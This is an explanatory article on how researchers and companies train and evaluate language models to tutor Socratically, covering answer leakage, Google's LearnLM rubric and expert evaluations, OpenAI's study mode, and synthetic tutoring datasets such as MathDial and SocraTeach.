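# Training language models to tutor Socratically: rubrics, synthetic dialogues, reward models and tests

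## What a Socratic tutor does and why chat models answer instead

Socratic tutoring is teaching mainly through questions and hints, so that the student works out the next step. It is named after Socrates, who in Plato's dialogues questions people until they see for themselves that a belief of theirs is wrong. In a mathematics lesson, it usually begins with a mistake. The tutor finds out what went wrong in the student's work and says only enough for the student to fix it. Most current large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can easily solve school exercises, but they tend to give the full solution as soon as a student asks. Since about 2023, researchers and companies have tried to change this and get the models to tutor Socratically.

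Three more terms come up often in this work. *Scaffolding* is temporary help, fitted to the student's level, which the tutor reduces as the student becomes able to work alone. *Answer leakage* happens when the tutor states the final answer or a step that the exercise leaves for the student to find. A *productive question* addresses the student's actual difficulty, moves the solution forward when answered, and is left for the student to answer.

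### One wrong price and four replies

A shop takes 25% off a $40 shirt and then adds 10% tax. A student writes, "15% off, so $34." The right price is $33, because the discount brings the shirt down to $30 and 10% of $30 is $3.

The student subtracted 10 from 25 and took 15% off $40. This is the same as taking the $10 discount and then adding $4 of tax, which is 10% of the original price. The arithmetic is correct, but the answer is a dollar too high because the student calculated both percentages on $40. A tutor might reply in one of the following four ways.

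| Reply | Wording | Names $33? | Gives away the missing step? | Points at the mistake? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare answer | "The price is $33." | Yes | No | No |
| Recipe | "Take 25% off $40. Then work out 10% of the new price and add it." | No | Yes | Yes |
| Vague question | "What could you do differently?" | No | No | No |
| Tax question | "Which price does the shop charge the tax on?" | No | No | Yes |

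A bare answer gives away the solution and leaves the student's misconception in place. If the same student then has to price a $60 shirt with 20% off and 5% tax, they will probably take 15% off again and write $51, when the correct price is $50.40.

The recipe is harder to catch because it doesn't contain the number 33. But this student was only missing the fact that the tax goes on the reduced price, and the words "10% of the new price" give that away, leaving two sums the student could already do. Whether a sentence leaks therefore depends on what the exercise was for. A student who knows the order of the steps and only needs practice with percentages would lose much less by reading the recipe.

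Researchers disagree about how much a tutor may reveal. *Towards Pedagogically Aligned LLM Tutors for Math Mistake Remediation* (Petukhova, Nguyen and Kochmar, 2026) lists five criteria for a good reply to a wrong solution. The reply should be factually correct, make clear that there is a mistake ("Nice try" does not), address the core misconception, avoid revealing the answer, and be clearly worded. Under these criteria, a tutor may give the answer to a substep when necessary, but not the final answer. The recipe could meet this standard, but it fails under the stricter definition of leakage above, so two projects that report low leakage may be measuring different things.

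The vague question has the opposite fault: it gives nothing away and would fit any wrong answer in any subject. A student who believes that percentages simply subtract has no reason to suspect that step, and may well recheck 15% of 40 instead. Petukhova and colleagues found such questions in SocraticLM, an earlier model trained on Socratic dialogues. About half of its replies were factually correct in their tests. After reading the replies, they concluded that this was partly because the model habitually asks generic follow-up questions, which seldom address the misconception and so seldom contain an error.

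The tax question is productive in the sense defined above because the student has to decide something, and either answer is useful. If the student says "the $30", that leads straight to the right price. If the student says "the $40", the tutor learns what the student believes and can then ask what a customer would owe if there were no tax. The question does give away a little, since it points the student to the tax. Every hint gives something away, and scaffolding is largely a matter of deciding how much. On the next shirt, the tutor might ask only how the student got the price, and narrow the question if that fails.

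A tutor should sometimes end by telling the student the answer, so one that never does would be a poor model to aim for. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* (2023) reproduces an exchange in which an English teacher wants another way to express 23%. The student offers "just less than a quarter". The teacher asks for a single word beginning with "u", the student is not sure, and the teacher supplies "just under a quarter". In the corpus of lessons that contains this exchange, the teacher's last move is labelled "scaffolding".

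### Why chat models answer instead

Software that asks tutoring questions is older than the chat model. AutoTutor, which Arthur Graesser and colleagues at the University of Memphis developed from the 1990s on, compared a student's typed answer with expected points and common misconceptions that its designers had written in advance, then chose a matching hint or prompt. *Opportunities and Challenges in Neural Dialog Tutoring* reports that dialogue tutors of this kind achieved learning gains comparable to human tutoring in specific domains. They also needed a great deal of material from teachers for each domain. Most followed rules and could not compose open-ended replies, so they could ask about a particular mistake only if someone had anticipated it.

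A chat model needs no such list. Its trouble comes from how developers train it. They first train a model to predict text, then turn it into an assistant through *post-training*. In this stage they typically show the model examples of good replies, collect people's judgements on which of two replies is better, and train the model to give more replies like the preferred ones.

Suppose a rater sees the shirt message and has to choose between a correct price with a neat explanation and the tax question. The explanation is complete and easy to check, while the tax question looks like the assistant is avoiding the job. The rater can't see how being told the answer hurts the student, because the harm only shows when the student tries the next shirt problem, after the conversation has ended.

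Google's LearnLM Team (2024) writes in *LearnLM* that today's systems present information by default, while learning is often a process of discovery. Petukhova and colleagues similarly argue that training for general helpfulness leads models to reveal solutions too early and fail to diagnose misconceptions. These are explanations, not measured results, and post-training is probably not the whole cause. Textbooks and web forums contain many problems followed directly by their solutions, so a model is trained on that pattern before any rater sees its replies.

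The pressure to answer works against every part of the tutor's job. A reply that ends in a question counts as unfinished. Raters like complete replies, but a complete reply to a student working on an exercise leaks the answer. Scaffolding depends on how the student copes over many turns, which a judgement on one reply can't take into account. Asking a productive question also takes more work than giving a good answer. To write "$33", a model only has to solve the problem, but to ask about the tax, it has to work out how the student arrived at $34.

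Small models are bad at reading a wrong solution accurately. Petukhova and colleagues sampled 1,000 tutor replies from each model and checked them for factual errors, such as wrong numbers from the problem or invented details of the student's work. For GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, 59% of replies passed when the student's solution was right and 16% passed when it was wrong. GPT-5 scored 95% or better in both cases, though it was also the judge. If those figures are roughly right, strong models can already read a wrong solution accurately, and training mainly has to change which reply they give.

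### The tools for changing it

Most projects combine a few standard tools, and the shirt is enough to explain them.

*Supervised fine-tuning* (SFT) is further training on example replies. The developer collects many conversations in which the tutor asks something like the tax question, then trains the model to imitate the tutor's replies. The data contains only good replies, so nothing in it marks the recipe as a mistake.

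A *preference pair* adds that information by giving two replies to the same conversation and marking the better one. For example, the tax question would be marked as better than the recipe. Either people or language models can write and mark these pairs. Petukhova and colleagues had GPT-5 write a good reply, then had a weaker model, GPT-4.1, make it worse in one chosen way, such as by revealing the answer.

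A *reward model* learns from judgements like these to score new replies. It is used mainly in *reinforcement learning*, where the tutor model writes replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes the high-scoring replies more likely. The score can also come from a *model judge*, an existing language model prompted to grade replies against written criteria. Model judges are inexpensive to run and need no training of their own, but they can be badly wrong about teaching. Petukhova and colleagues cite earlier work in which Prometheus2's grades correlated poorly, and often negatively, with human judgements of tutoring.

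A *simulated student* is a language model that plays the learner. The developer instructs it to hold the misconception that percentages subtract, then checks whether it reaches $33 after a few turns with the tutor. This allows training on whole conversations without using real children. However, the model can very likely work out the price itself, so it may give up the misconception sooner than a twelve-year-old would.

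Two automatic scores are obvious choices with these tools, and the recipe does well on both. A program that searches the reply for "33" won't find it. A program that checks whether the simulated student gets the right price will also pass the recipe, perhaps more often than the tax question, because the recipe leaves the student only arithmetic to do. A score can penalize the recipe only if it takes into account which step this student was missing.

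### Instructing a model and training it

Instructing a chat model to tutor is much quicker than training it to. A *system instruction* is text that a developer or teacher sets before the conversation, for example "guide the student with questions and do not give the answer". The model reads the instruction along with the student's messages, but its internal parameters stay the same, so it goes back to answering when the instruction is removed. Training changes those parameters, so the new behaviour can persist without an instruction.

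Instructions cost almost nothing, and a teacher can rewrite one in a minute. The GPT-4 tutor that researchers tested in Turkish schools relied on instructions. But the model has to keep following them through a long conversation, even though post-training has made other responses likely and the student may be pushing for the answer. Training takes data and computing power, and a separately trained tutor falls behind when a better general model comes out. Developers can also combine the two approaches, as Google did when it trained LearnLM to follow tutoring instructions more faithfully.

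The best-known example of using instructions alone is study mode, which OpenAI added to ChatGPT on 29 July 2025. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* (2025) describes it as offering guiding questions, hints and knowledge checks in place of outright answers. It runs on custom system instructions that OpenAI wrote with teachers, scientists and pedagogy experts. The same day, the software developer Simon Willison (2025) asked ChatGPT for those instructions in several ways, got the same text each time, and concluded that it was probably genuine.

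OpenAI said that using instructions let it learn quickly from student feedback but caused "some inconsistent behavior and mistakes across conversations". It planned to train the behaviour into its main models once it knew what worked. Students could switch the mode off during a conversation.

Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) illustrates the inconsistency. The reviewer, a writing teacher, deliberately wrote 0.000084 with the wrong power of ten, and study mode caught the error and gave step-by-step guidance. The essay session went worse. ChatGPT first said it wouldn't write the paper, but then it listed arguments to choose from, offered a thesis sentence with three blanks to fill in, and finally rewrote the reviewer's opening paragraph as an "example". It never wrote a whole essay, but it did much of the thinking that the assignment was meant to teach. This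 is one person's experience with a product that changes often, so it shows that the failure occurs but not how frequently.

In March 2026, OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) still attributed study mode to custom system instructions. The critical blog post *Another death in the AI-in-education family*, apparently from that spring, reported that the option had vanished from ChatGPT's menu. An OpenAI researcher had said in a debate that ChatGPT would now detect when students were studying and withhold answers on its own. OpenAI's press office told the blogger that typing "/" still opened the mode, but this worked on the web and not in the mobile app.

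By August, study mode was easy to find again. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens* (2026) included it in the version for users under 18. That version has reminders that direct teenagers to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut on homework, and "Study Hours" during which the mode is on by default. The current help page, OpenAI's *Using study mode in ChatGPT*, lists it for all plans and all ChatGPT models. Neither page mentions the training that OpenAI planned in 2025. The help page warns that study mode may sometimes give a direct answer, and advises students to ask for hints instead. Some university and school workspaces can make the mode compulsory for ordinary chats. In most other accounts, a student who just wants the answer can delete the "Study" tag from the message box and ask again.

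## LearnLM: teaching principles turned into a rubric and training data

OpenAI released study mode using only instructions and left the training for later. More than a year earlier, in May 2024, *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education* (Jurenka, Kunesch et al., 2024) described LearnLM-Tutor, a version of Gemini 1.0 that Google had fine-tuned on tutoring conversations.

The LearnLM team first tried giving the model instructions. Telling it to ask for the student's grade level and choose its words accordingly worked well. Getting it to teach was harder, because most of what a good tutor does proved too nuanced to write down. The results were also inconsistent, which the team attributed to behavior the model had learned in earlier training.

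### What teachers and learners asked for

The team held two workshops in the UK to find out how the tutor should behave. One had 60 learners, mostly university students, and the other had 34 educators, mostly high school teachers of science and mathematics. Many of the learners already used chatbots and were happy to work around their faults. The educators worried about cheating, false statements, and replies too long for students to take in easily.

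The team also followed three adults through an online Python course. In some sessions, researchers typed the tutor's replies themselves in a chat window, which let them try out a tutor before building one. The learners wanted short messages, small steps and frequent checks of what they knew. They didn't want the tutor to give too much away, because they were proud of working things out. In separate interviews, six teachers and academics similarly said a tutor should let learners come up with the solution, ask questions to find out what they have understood, and notice when they are struggling. Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University and on YouTube, worked with Google on a chatbot for his own students, and its first rule was not to just give away the answer.

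There was plenty of agreement, but much of it came from people who wanted to learn, including the three Python students, who had chosen the subject out of interest. A fourteen-year-old with homework due the next morning might have asked for something else.

### Conversations to imitate

The team knew of only four public datasets of human tutoring, all with serious flaws, so it made its own data for SFT. It trained five successive versions of the tutor, changing the data mix along the way.

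To collect real tutoring data, the team paid educators and learners to work together over text chat. The conversations drifted off topic, included remarks such as "looks like our time is up", and varied a lot in quality. Some tutors talked about their own lives, which an AI tutor shouldn't copy. The first two versions of the model were trained on this data and taught poorly, and the team left the data out from the third version on.

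Most of the replacement was synthetic dialogue, meaning conversations in which a language model writes one or both sides. In one set, one model played the learner and another the tutor. The learner model picked a state such as "make mistake" and wrote a flawed solution, and the tutor model's prompt then included that state. In the shirt example from the previous section, the tutor model would know before replying that $34 was a deliberate error. This makes a good reply easier to write than it would be with a real student, whose mistakes aren't labelled. Researchers filtered and edited the dialogues, which were fairly consistent but sometimes stilted.

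A second set started from GSM8k, a collection of school word problems with worked solutions. One version of the collection turns each solution step into a question. The team used those questions as the tutor's lines and had a model write the student's. For the shirt, the questions would be roughly "What does the shirt cost after the discount?" and then "How much tax does the shop add to that price?" The tutor's mathematics was likely to be right because people had written the solutions. But the questions follow the order of the solution, and the second one gives away what this student was missing. Another model then rewrote the conversations to improve the teaching, which may have removed some of these giveaways.

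Teachers helped write a small number of "golden conversations", the most carefully made examples. Each had to show a set of behaviours, such as adjusting an explanation after the learner gave feedback. The writers used a language model to brainstorm and draft, but the work was still slow. The team gave these conversations extra weight when it trained the final version, LearnLM-Tutor.

Jurenka and colleagues concluded that examples with more human input taught style, such as when to pause or encourage, while more synthetic examples taught substance, such as how to find and correct a mistake. This is plausible, but comparing successive versions of the model isn't a clean test of it. Between the second and third versions, the team removed the human tutoring data and added both the GSM8k dialogues and the first golden conversations, so the effects of these changes can't be separated.

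LearnLM-Tutor improved only modestly on Gemini 1.0 given a good tutoring instruction. Learners spent 45 minutes with one of the two tutors. Those who used LearnLM-Tutor gave higher ratings on most of seven questions, but the only statistically significant difference was in how confident they felt about applying what they had learned on their own. Teaching experts who read role-played lessons scored LearnLM-Tutor higher on nearly every criterion, but only two differences were significant. Both were for skills a Socratic tutor needs, asking questions that make the student think and giving the student openings to engage. The team had not yet used reinforcement learning to teach tutoring, although it considered this the most promising method.

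LearnLM-Tutor scored worse than earlier versions on not giving away answers too quickly because the team had deliberately steered it towards holding back less. Users had complained that the earlier versions asked unnecessary questions, which slowed their learning and frustrated them. Over the same period, the model's ratings for asking questions appropriately improved.

Arizona State University offered the tutor in an online programming course, where 74 students tried it, and the researchers interviewed ten active users. Nine preferred it to the course's other sources of help, mainly because it replied at once. Three weren't confident that they could keep learning to code without it, even though the tutor is supposed to make students more independent.

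### Leaving the definition to the teacher

After the May report, schools, companies, non-profit organizations and government agencies wrote to Google, and the team held more than 20 follow-up interviews. In its December 2024 report, *LearnLM*, the team stopped trying to write a single definition of good tutoring, because the right behaviour varies too much with age, subject, culture and product. It decided that teachers or developers should choose how the tutor behaves.

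In the shirt problem, for example, giving the recipe ("Take 25% off $40. Then work out 10% of the new price and add it") ruins a lesson on which price the tax applies to, but does little harm in a class that is only practising percentages. The student's message, "15% off, so $34", could come from either class, so the model can't tell from it which reply the teacher would want. One line in the system instruction can specify that.

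Developers had also told the team that they most wanted a model that would reliably follow instructions such as "do not give away the answer", even when a student tries to get round them. Fine-tuning a separate model for each product was impractical, so instructions would remain the main tool, although in May the team had found them too crude to convey good teaching. It now planned to train the model to follow them better, an aim it called *pedagogical instruction following*.

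The drawback is that the tutoring depends on the instructions the model is given. If a teacher's instruction tells it to explain everything at once, a model trained this way is likely to do so, even if that is bad for the class. And a student who opens a chatbot with no tutoring instruction will probably get the ordinary assistant.

### Training the model to follow the instruction

The training again began with SFT, but this time each example conversation opened with a system instruction that described the teaching behaviour in that conversation.

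The instruction has to be specific because SFT trains the model to predict the tutor's reply. Suppose two conversations about the shirt both open with "You are a helpful maths tutor", but in one the tutor gives the recipe and in the other it asks which price the shop charges the tax on. The instruction doesn't help predict which reply comes next, so the model learns to ignore it. The team warns that vague instructions have this effect. If one conversation opens with "remind the student of the steps" and the other with "never state a step the student left out", the model has to use the instruction to predict the reply.

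Next, the team collected human preferences. It started each conversation from a different instruction and asked raters to label the model's candidate replies at each turn by how closely they followed that instruction. It then trained a reward model on these labels for use in reinforcement learning. The team found that SFT improved instruction following somewhat and that reinforcement learning was significantly more effective. It attributes this to the ratings capturing subtle differences in how a model interprets an instruction over a long conversation. It published no figures for this comparison and didn't give the sizes of its datasets.

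The raters judged how well each reply followed its instructions. If the instruction is to remind the student of the steps, the recipe should score higher than the tax question. The team intended this, but many instructions are open to interpretation. A rater who has never taught may not know what "use scaffolding" requires in a particular reply. The team doesn't say whether its training raters were teachers or general annotators, though it does describe the experts who later tested the model.

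In May, the team had taken a finished Gemini model and trained it further. Now it mixed its tutoring data into Gemini's post-training at the SFT, reward-model and reinforcement-learning stages, an approach it calls *co-training*. Training a finished model on narrow data can damage other abilities, such as reasoning or factual accuracy, and mixing the tutoring data with Gemini's other post-training data helps prevent that.

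The system instructions make the mixture workable. Gemini's ordinary examples mostly show an assistant giving information, while many tutoring examples show one withholding it. Without an instruction to separate the two cases, the model would learn contradictory replies to similar messages. Co-training also made it easier to reuse the tutoring data when Google changed Gemini. The resulting model, called LearnLM, was based on Gemini 1.5 Pro.

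### The rubric

Testing the model still required some general idea of good teaching. The team used a pedagogy rubric, a list of criteria that experts score separately. Its five categories come from principles that the team had drawn from learning science and its workshops for the May report. The team then turned these principles into observable behaviours with teachers' help.

The December version has 29 items, with 25 in the five categories and four on overall quality. An expert reads a whole conversation and rates each item on a seven-point scale from "Strongly disagree" to "Strongly agree", or marks it as not applicable. The table applies one item from each group to the four replies about the shirt: the bare answer, the recipe, the vague question ("What could you do differently?") and the tax question.

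| Category | Items | Example | Applied to the shirt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load (how much the student must take in at once) | 9 | "The tutor's responses are clear and easy to follow." | The bare answer and the recipe do well. |
| Active learning | 4 | "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly." | The bare answer fails. Judges could disagree about the recipe. |
| Metacognition (the student's awareness of their own thinking) | 4 | "The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes." | The tax question does this. The recipe corrects the mistake for the student. |
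| Curiosity | 3 | The tutor responds well to frustration or discouragement. | This depends on what the tutor does if the next price is wrong too. |
| Adaptivity | 5 | "The tutor does not withhold information unproductively." | The vague question fails if the student has no idea where to look. |
| Overall | 4 | The tutor's statements contain no inaccuracies. | All four replies pass. |

The recipe does better on this rubric than it should. Nine items concern how the tutor presents information, and a short, orderly explanation satisfies nearly all of them. Only one item is directly about giving away answers, and an expert could read "answers" to mean just the final price. No item covers whether a question addresses the student's misconception, though a strict judge might count that under adapting to the student's needs. The rubric also omits whether the tutor reduced its help as the student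 improved, which is half of what scaffolding means.

A tutor also has to satisfy both the item on giving away answers and the item on withholding information, which are in tension. The rubric leaves the expert to decide when help comes too early or too late. That is reasonable for a human who can read the whole conversation, but the rubric's gaps become more serious when someone trains a model to score well on it, as the later PEARL project did.

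### What the experts preferred

For the main test, the team wrote 49 scenarios based on requests from schools, companies and Google's product groups. Each specifies the student's goal, personality and first message, a rough plan for the conversation, and the tutor's system instruction. In one scenario, a student's Python program miscounts the vowels and consonants in a sentence because it overlooks capital vowels and counts punctuation as consonants. The student wants a quick fix and volunteers no information. The system instruction requires the tutor to be brief and to guide the student without handing over code, and it includes two threats to fire the tutor for disobeying.

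Experts with advanced degrees and at least two years of tutoring experience played the students. Each went through the same scenario with LearnLM and one other model, in random order and without knowing which was which. A separate group with the same qualifications read the two conversations, scored each on the rubric, and then compared them. Even in the latest version of the report, the team gives the size of the first group as 186 in one place and 168 in another, and the size of the second as 248 and 228. Together the two groups produced 2,360 conversations and 10,192 expert assessments.

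The judges favoured LearnLM over all three competitors, with an average *preference strength* of +31% against OpenAI's GPT-4o, +11% against Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and +13% against the original Gemini 1.5 Pro. These competitors were leading models in October 2024, but their makers have since replaced them.

Judges compared the tutors on a scale from −3 (the other tutor was much better) through 0 (about the same) to +3 (LearnLM was much better). The team doesn't give a formula for preference strength, but the natural reading is the average rating divided by the maximum of 3. If every judge had called LearnLM "slightly better", the result would be +33%. On this reading, the 31% lead over GPT-4o averaged just under one step on the scale, and the other two leads a little over a third of a step. The 31% doesn't mean that LearnLM won 31% of the comparisons, or 31% more than GPT-4o. The result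 against Gemini could arise if 39% of judges found LearnLM slightly better and the rest saw no difference.

That smaller lead over Gemini is the best evidence that the training helped, because LearnLM was adapted from that model, while GPT-4o and Claude differ from LearnLM in many other ways. LearnLM also had the highest average in every rubric category, and stood out on active learning, metacognition and curiosity.

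The experts who had played the students were less impressed. They preferred LearnLM to GPT-4o but had no substantial preference between LearnLM and either Claude or Gemini. In the sample of 203 written explanations that the team analysed, experts who favoured LearnLM often praised it for keeping to the topic and making them work for the answer. One who did not favour it called it "too reticent to help by giving answers" when the student clearly needed them, and another found it a bit patronizing.

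Both groups were experienced tutors, so expertise is unlikely to explain the difference. The players had just spent about half an hour acting as students, some of them lazy or distracted, and may have judged the tutor as such a student would. The judges filled in 29 rubric items for each conversation before choosing the better tutor, which could have drawn their attention to the qualities the team valued. They also had to say which tutor followed its system instruction better, which is what LearnLM had been trained to do.

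> A smaller trial with medical scenarios seems at first to repeat this split.

Eighteen medical students played the learners, and nine physicians who teach judged the conversations. The physicians consistently preferred LearnLM to Gemini 1.5 Pro, while the students had no decisive preference. But the students' average preference for LearnLM on enjoyment was +9.9%, higher than the physicians' +6.1% on tutoring quality. The study may simply have had too few students to show a decisive preference.

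None of these experts was learning the material as a real student would, and nobody tested what a student could do afterwards. The team acknowledges that it's unclear how well rubric scores translate into learning. Trials with students in the UK and Sierra Leone came later.

### From LearnLM to Guided Learning

Google intended to keep a separate tutoring model only briefly. It added some of the LearnLM improvements to Gemini 2.0 in December 2024, and by May 2025 it had integrated LearnLM's teaching abilities into Gemini 2.5. That month, *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025) tested the merged model.

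An *arena* ranks models through blind, head-to-head comparisons. The best-known one, Chatbot Arena, sends both models the same message at every turn, so neither can direct the conversation. The LearnLM Team instead had 189 educators hold a full conversation with each model, again using a bank of 49 scenarios. A second group of 206 experts judged the 1,333 pairs of conversations on the 25 rubric items from the five categories.

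Excluding ties, the judges preferred Gemini 2.5 Pro in 73.2% of its match-ups. It won 81.8% against GPT-4o, 74.2% against OpenAI's o3, 71.3% against Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 61.0% against ChatGPT-4o, the version of GPT-4o then running in the ChatGPT app. These percentages count a narrow win the same as a clear one, so they can't be compared with the +13% from December. The arena also had no Gemini model without the tutoring data, so the effect of that data can't be separated from that of Google's other improvements.

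The educators playing students again saw less difference between the tutors than the judges did. They ranked Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT-4o equal on helping them reach their learning goal, while the judges put Gemini clearly first. One educator wrote of ChatGPT-4o, "As a lazy student, I'd have loved it", but thought it a bad tutor. Participants often praised Gemini's refusal to hand over answers, though a few found this rigid or even rude.

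The team also ran a narrower test of whether the models could tell correct student work from mistaken work, using mathematics conversations from Khan Academy, which offers free online lessons. Gemini 2.5 Pro was right 87.4% of the time and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 85.8%. Both models misjudged about one in five of the students' wrong answers, with Claude slightly ahead (80.7% judged correctly, against 80.1%). Gemini 2.5 Pro itself did the marking, so such small differences mean little.

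In the discussion, the team suggests that Socratic questioning may work less well for an AI tutor than for a human teacher. When a teacher asks a student to do most of the reasoning, the student goes along with it partly out of trust and respect. People tend to see an AI system as a service, so they may be less willing to struggle through its questions and more inclined to take a shortcut. If so, a model could copy a good teacher's questions perfectly and still get less effort from the student. The arena couldn't test this because its students were educators who had agreed to take part.

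Google brought this work to ordinary users on 6 August 2025 with Guided Learning, a mode in the Gemini app. Google's *New study tools in the Gemini app to help you learn more* (2025) describes it as giving step-by-step help instead of an answer. *Guided Learning in Gemini* (Heymans, 2025) adds that it asks probing, open-ended questions and can include diagrams, videos and quizzes. Heymans, Google's vice-president for learning, writes that LearnLM came about because better prompting alone hadn't been enough to make a good learning tool. The announcement doesn't say whether the mode still gives Gemini a tutoring instruction when a student turns it on, but it presumably does, since LearnLM's training prepared the model to follow such instructions.

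According to Fast Company Middle East, Guided Learning was rolling out worldwide to free and paid users. Teachers can post a link to it in Google Classroom, which is software for setting and collecting schoolwork. Engadget's *Gemini's new Guided Learning mode can quiz students* describes it as a toggle in the prompt box. Students could therefore get round it as easily as OpenAI's study mode, released eight days earlier. Maginative's *Google Launches Guided Learning for Gemini, Joining the AI Tutor Arms Race* noted at the launch that students could switch back to direct answers.

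## SocraTeach: Socratic dialogues written by language models

Teachers wrote Google's best training examples for LearnLM, but slowly and in small numbers. Other researchers have faced the same shortage with much less money, and most have responded by letting language models write more and more of the conversation.

### What people can write by hand

*Can Language Models Employ the Socratic Method?* (Al-Hossami, Bunescu and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset of conversations in which a beginner gets help with a faulty Python program. Ten contributors, all experienced computer science instructors, teaching assistants or tutors, wrote both sides of the 151 dialogues, which contain 3,495 utterances and cover 57 bugs in 38 short exercises.

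The total is small because the contributors had to write every distinct reply that might help at each point, since nobody can know which would best suit a particular student. In one example, a student's factorial function returns 0 for every number from 1 up because its loop begins by multiplying by 0. The instructor could ask the student to explain, line by line, what happens when the input is 1. The instructor could also ask a more pointed question, what `range(n)` does, which directs the student close to the bug. The dataset excludes any reply that gives the corrected line.

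This is hard even for experts. One contributor wrote replies for five dialogues that colleagues had already completed. About 77% of the replies were good, but they covered only 46% of the good replies on record. GPT-4 scored about 43% on both measures in a separate sample. Al-Hossami and colleagues sorted the models' poor replies into four kinds: irrelevant, repeated, too direct, and premature (suggesting a change to the code before the student has found the problem).

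The team also fine-tuned some small models on the dataset, but these did very poorly on exercises they hadn't seen. The team attributes this to the models' lack of earlier exposure to Socratic questioning and conversations about code, though 151 dialogues is also very little to learn from. The dataset has been more useful for testing models than for training them.

When a model plays the student, people have to write only the teacher's half of the dialogue. Macina, Daheim and colleagues (2023) used this method in *MathDial* to collect 2,861 dialogues about GSM8k word problems from 91 people with teaching experience. To find a plausible mistake for each problem, they had ChatGPT solve it 50 times and took its most common wrong answer. InstructGPT, an earlier OpenAI model, then played a student who had given that answer.

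Before writing each reply, the teacher had to label it as one of four moves:

- *Focus* directs the student to the next step, as in "So what should you do next?"
- *Probing* asks the student to explain or test an idea.
- *Telling* reveals a strategy or an answer.
- *Generic* covers greetings and other small talk.

Focus was the most common move, at 37% of replies, and telling was the least common, though teachers used it more as conversations went on and students got stuck. The teachers reported clearing up the confusion in almost 89% of conversations, about 75% mainly with questions and about 14% by revealing most of the answer.

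ChatGPT did far worse as a tutor. It revealed the solution 66% of the time, and more than half of its feedback was incorrect. Macina and colleagues then fine-tuned Flan-T5, a model of only 780 million parameters, on the teachers' replies and had it teach the InstructGPT student. The table shows how often the student reached the right answer and how often the tutor stated it before the student did.

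| Tutor | Solved within 5 turns | Told within 5 turns | Solved within 10 turns | Told within 10 turns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only asks "What is the next step?" | 25% | 0% | 25% | 0% |
| ChatGPT | 29% | 16% | 53% | 32% |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 | 30% | under 1% | 39% | 4% |
| Human teachers | 59% | under 1% | 82% | 4% |

After five turns, the small model matched ChatGPT on solved problems and rarely told students the answer. After ten, ChatGPT was well ahead, though some of its students may have just repeated what it had told them. Here too, "telling" means stating the final answer, so a tutor that gave the student with the shirt problem the whole method without stating $33 would not be counted as telling.

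### Replacing the teacher as well

MathDial needed a human teacher for every conversation. In *SocraticLM* (NeurIPS 2024), Liu, Huang and colleagues built a dataset, SocraTeach, without a teacher in each conversation. GPT-4 wrote nearly all of it, and it has about twelve times as many dialogues as MathDial.

SocraTeach uses 11,147 primary-school problems from GSM8K and a similar collection called MAWPS, each broken into guiding questions. GSM8K already included these questions, and GPT-4 wrote them for MAWPS. A bare calculation doesn't get its own question, so for the shirt the questions might be "What does the shirt cost after the discount?" and "What does the customer pay in all?" Each problem has 3.29 questions on average. They serve as an outline, which keeps the teaching style consistent across thousands of lessons.

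GPT-4 then plays three roles. The *Teacher* opens with the first guiding question and works through the rest as the *Student* replies. The Teacher's instructions are to ask questions and not give the answer. The *Dean* reads each of the Teacher's messages after the first before the Student sees it, and rewrites it if it breaks a rule. The Dean's rules forbid stating an answer or solution directly, unless the Student is struggling with a concept or asking about common knowledge. When the Student makes a mistake, the Teacher must hint at it through a question. The Teacher's messages must also be fluent and sound like a teacher's, without phrases such as "let me ask you".

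Before each reply, the Student picks one of six *cognitive states*. In five of them the student is weak in one respect:

- understanding the problem
- understanding the teacher's instruction
- calculating
- knowing the relevant material
- wanting to learn

In the sixth, the student is strong in all five. The Teacher's prompt includes an example of how to respond to whichever state the Student has picked.

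In an invented lesson on the shirt, the Teacher asks, "What does the shirt cost after the discount?" The Student picks the weak-knowledge state and replies, "25% off and 10% tax makes 15% off, so it's $34?" The Teacher drafts, "Nice try! The discount brings the shirt to $30. Can you calculate 10% of $30 and add it?" The Dean rejects this draft because it leaves the Student only a calculation to do, and changes it to "Nice try! But which price does the shop charge the tax on?" The Student picks the sixth state and replies, "Oh, the new price! 10% of $30 is $3, so it's $33." The Teacher writes, "Excellent! You've found the price," and ends the lesson.

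The Dean's change is an improvement. An example in Liu and colleagues' paper has the same kind of correction. In it, Julie read 12 pages yesterday and twice as many today. When the student guesses 12 pages for today, the Teacher asks for 12 times 2, and the Dean replaces this with a question about how many pages she would have read today. The student in the shirt lesson is less convincing. The child believes that percentages subtract but becomes good at everything after one question, because the Student picks a new state each time it speaks.

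The pipeline produced 35,151 dialogues, averaging 5.28 rounds each. The team then added 22,000 single exchanges, each with one student message and one tutor reply, to cover situations that were rare in the full dialogues. The student messages in these exchanges are 10,000 wrong answers, 6,000 questions, 4,000 correct answers in varied wording, and 2,000 irrelevant remarks such as "How's the weather today?" The whole dataset contains about 208,000 exchanges, counting each round of a dialogue as one.

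### Keeping a tutor that can do the sums

Liu and colleagues used SFT to turn ChatGLM3-6B, an open Chinese model with six billion parameters, into SocraticLM. They trained it to produce each of the Teacher's messages from the conversation up to that point. The prompt also included the problem, the correct answer and a worked solution, but not the guiding questions. If it had included them, the model could have learned just to copy the next one.

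Training on the dialogues alone halved the model's accuracy on GSM8K, from 62.4% to 31.2%. This kind of loss is known as *catastrophic forgetting*. The team therefore added ordinary worked problems, and used three strategies to make the two kinds of data work together:

1. It trained on the dialogues first and the worked problems afterwards, with about one worked problem for every ten dialogue examples.
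2. It gave each kind of data its own instruction, so that the model could tell whether to teach or to solve.
3. It showed some of the worked problems with a solved example in the prompt and the rest without one.

The table shows the results when the team left out one part at a time. The teaching score is the overall measure explained below, and GPT-4 scores 0.50 on it.

| Version | Teaching score | GSM8K | MAWPS |
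|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGLM3-6B before training | 0.11 | 62.4% | 79.8% |
| SocraticLM | 0.62 | 60.6% | 81.4% |
| Without worked problems | 0.58 | 31.2% | 70.1% |
| Without training in sequence | 0.54 | 15.9% | 64.6% |
| Without separate instructions | 0.02 | 32.0% | 62.5% |
| Without solved examples in prompts | 0.56 | 60.5% | 80.4% |

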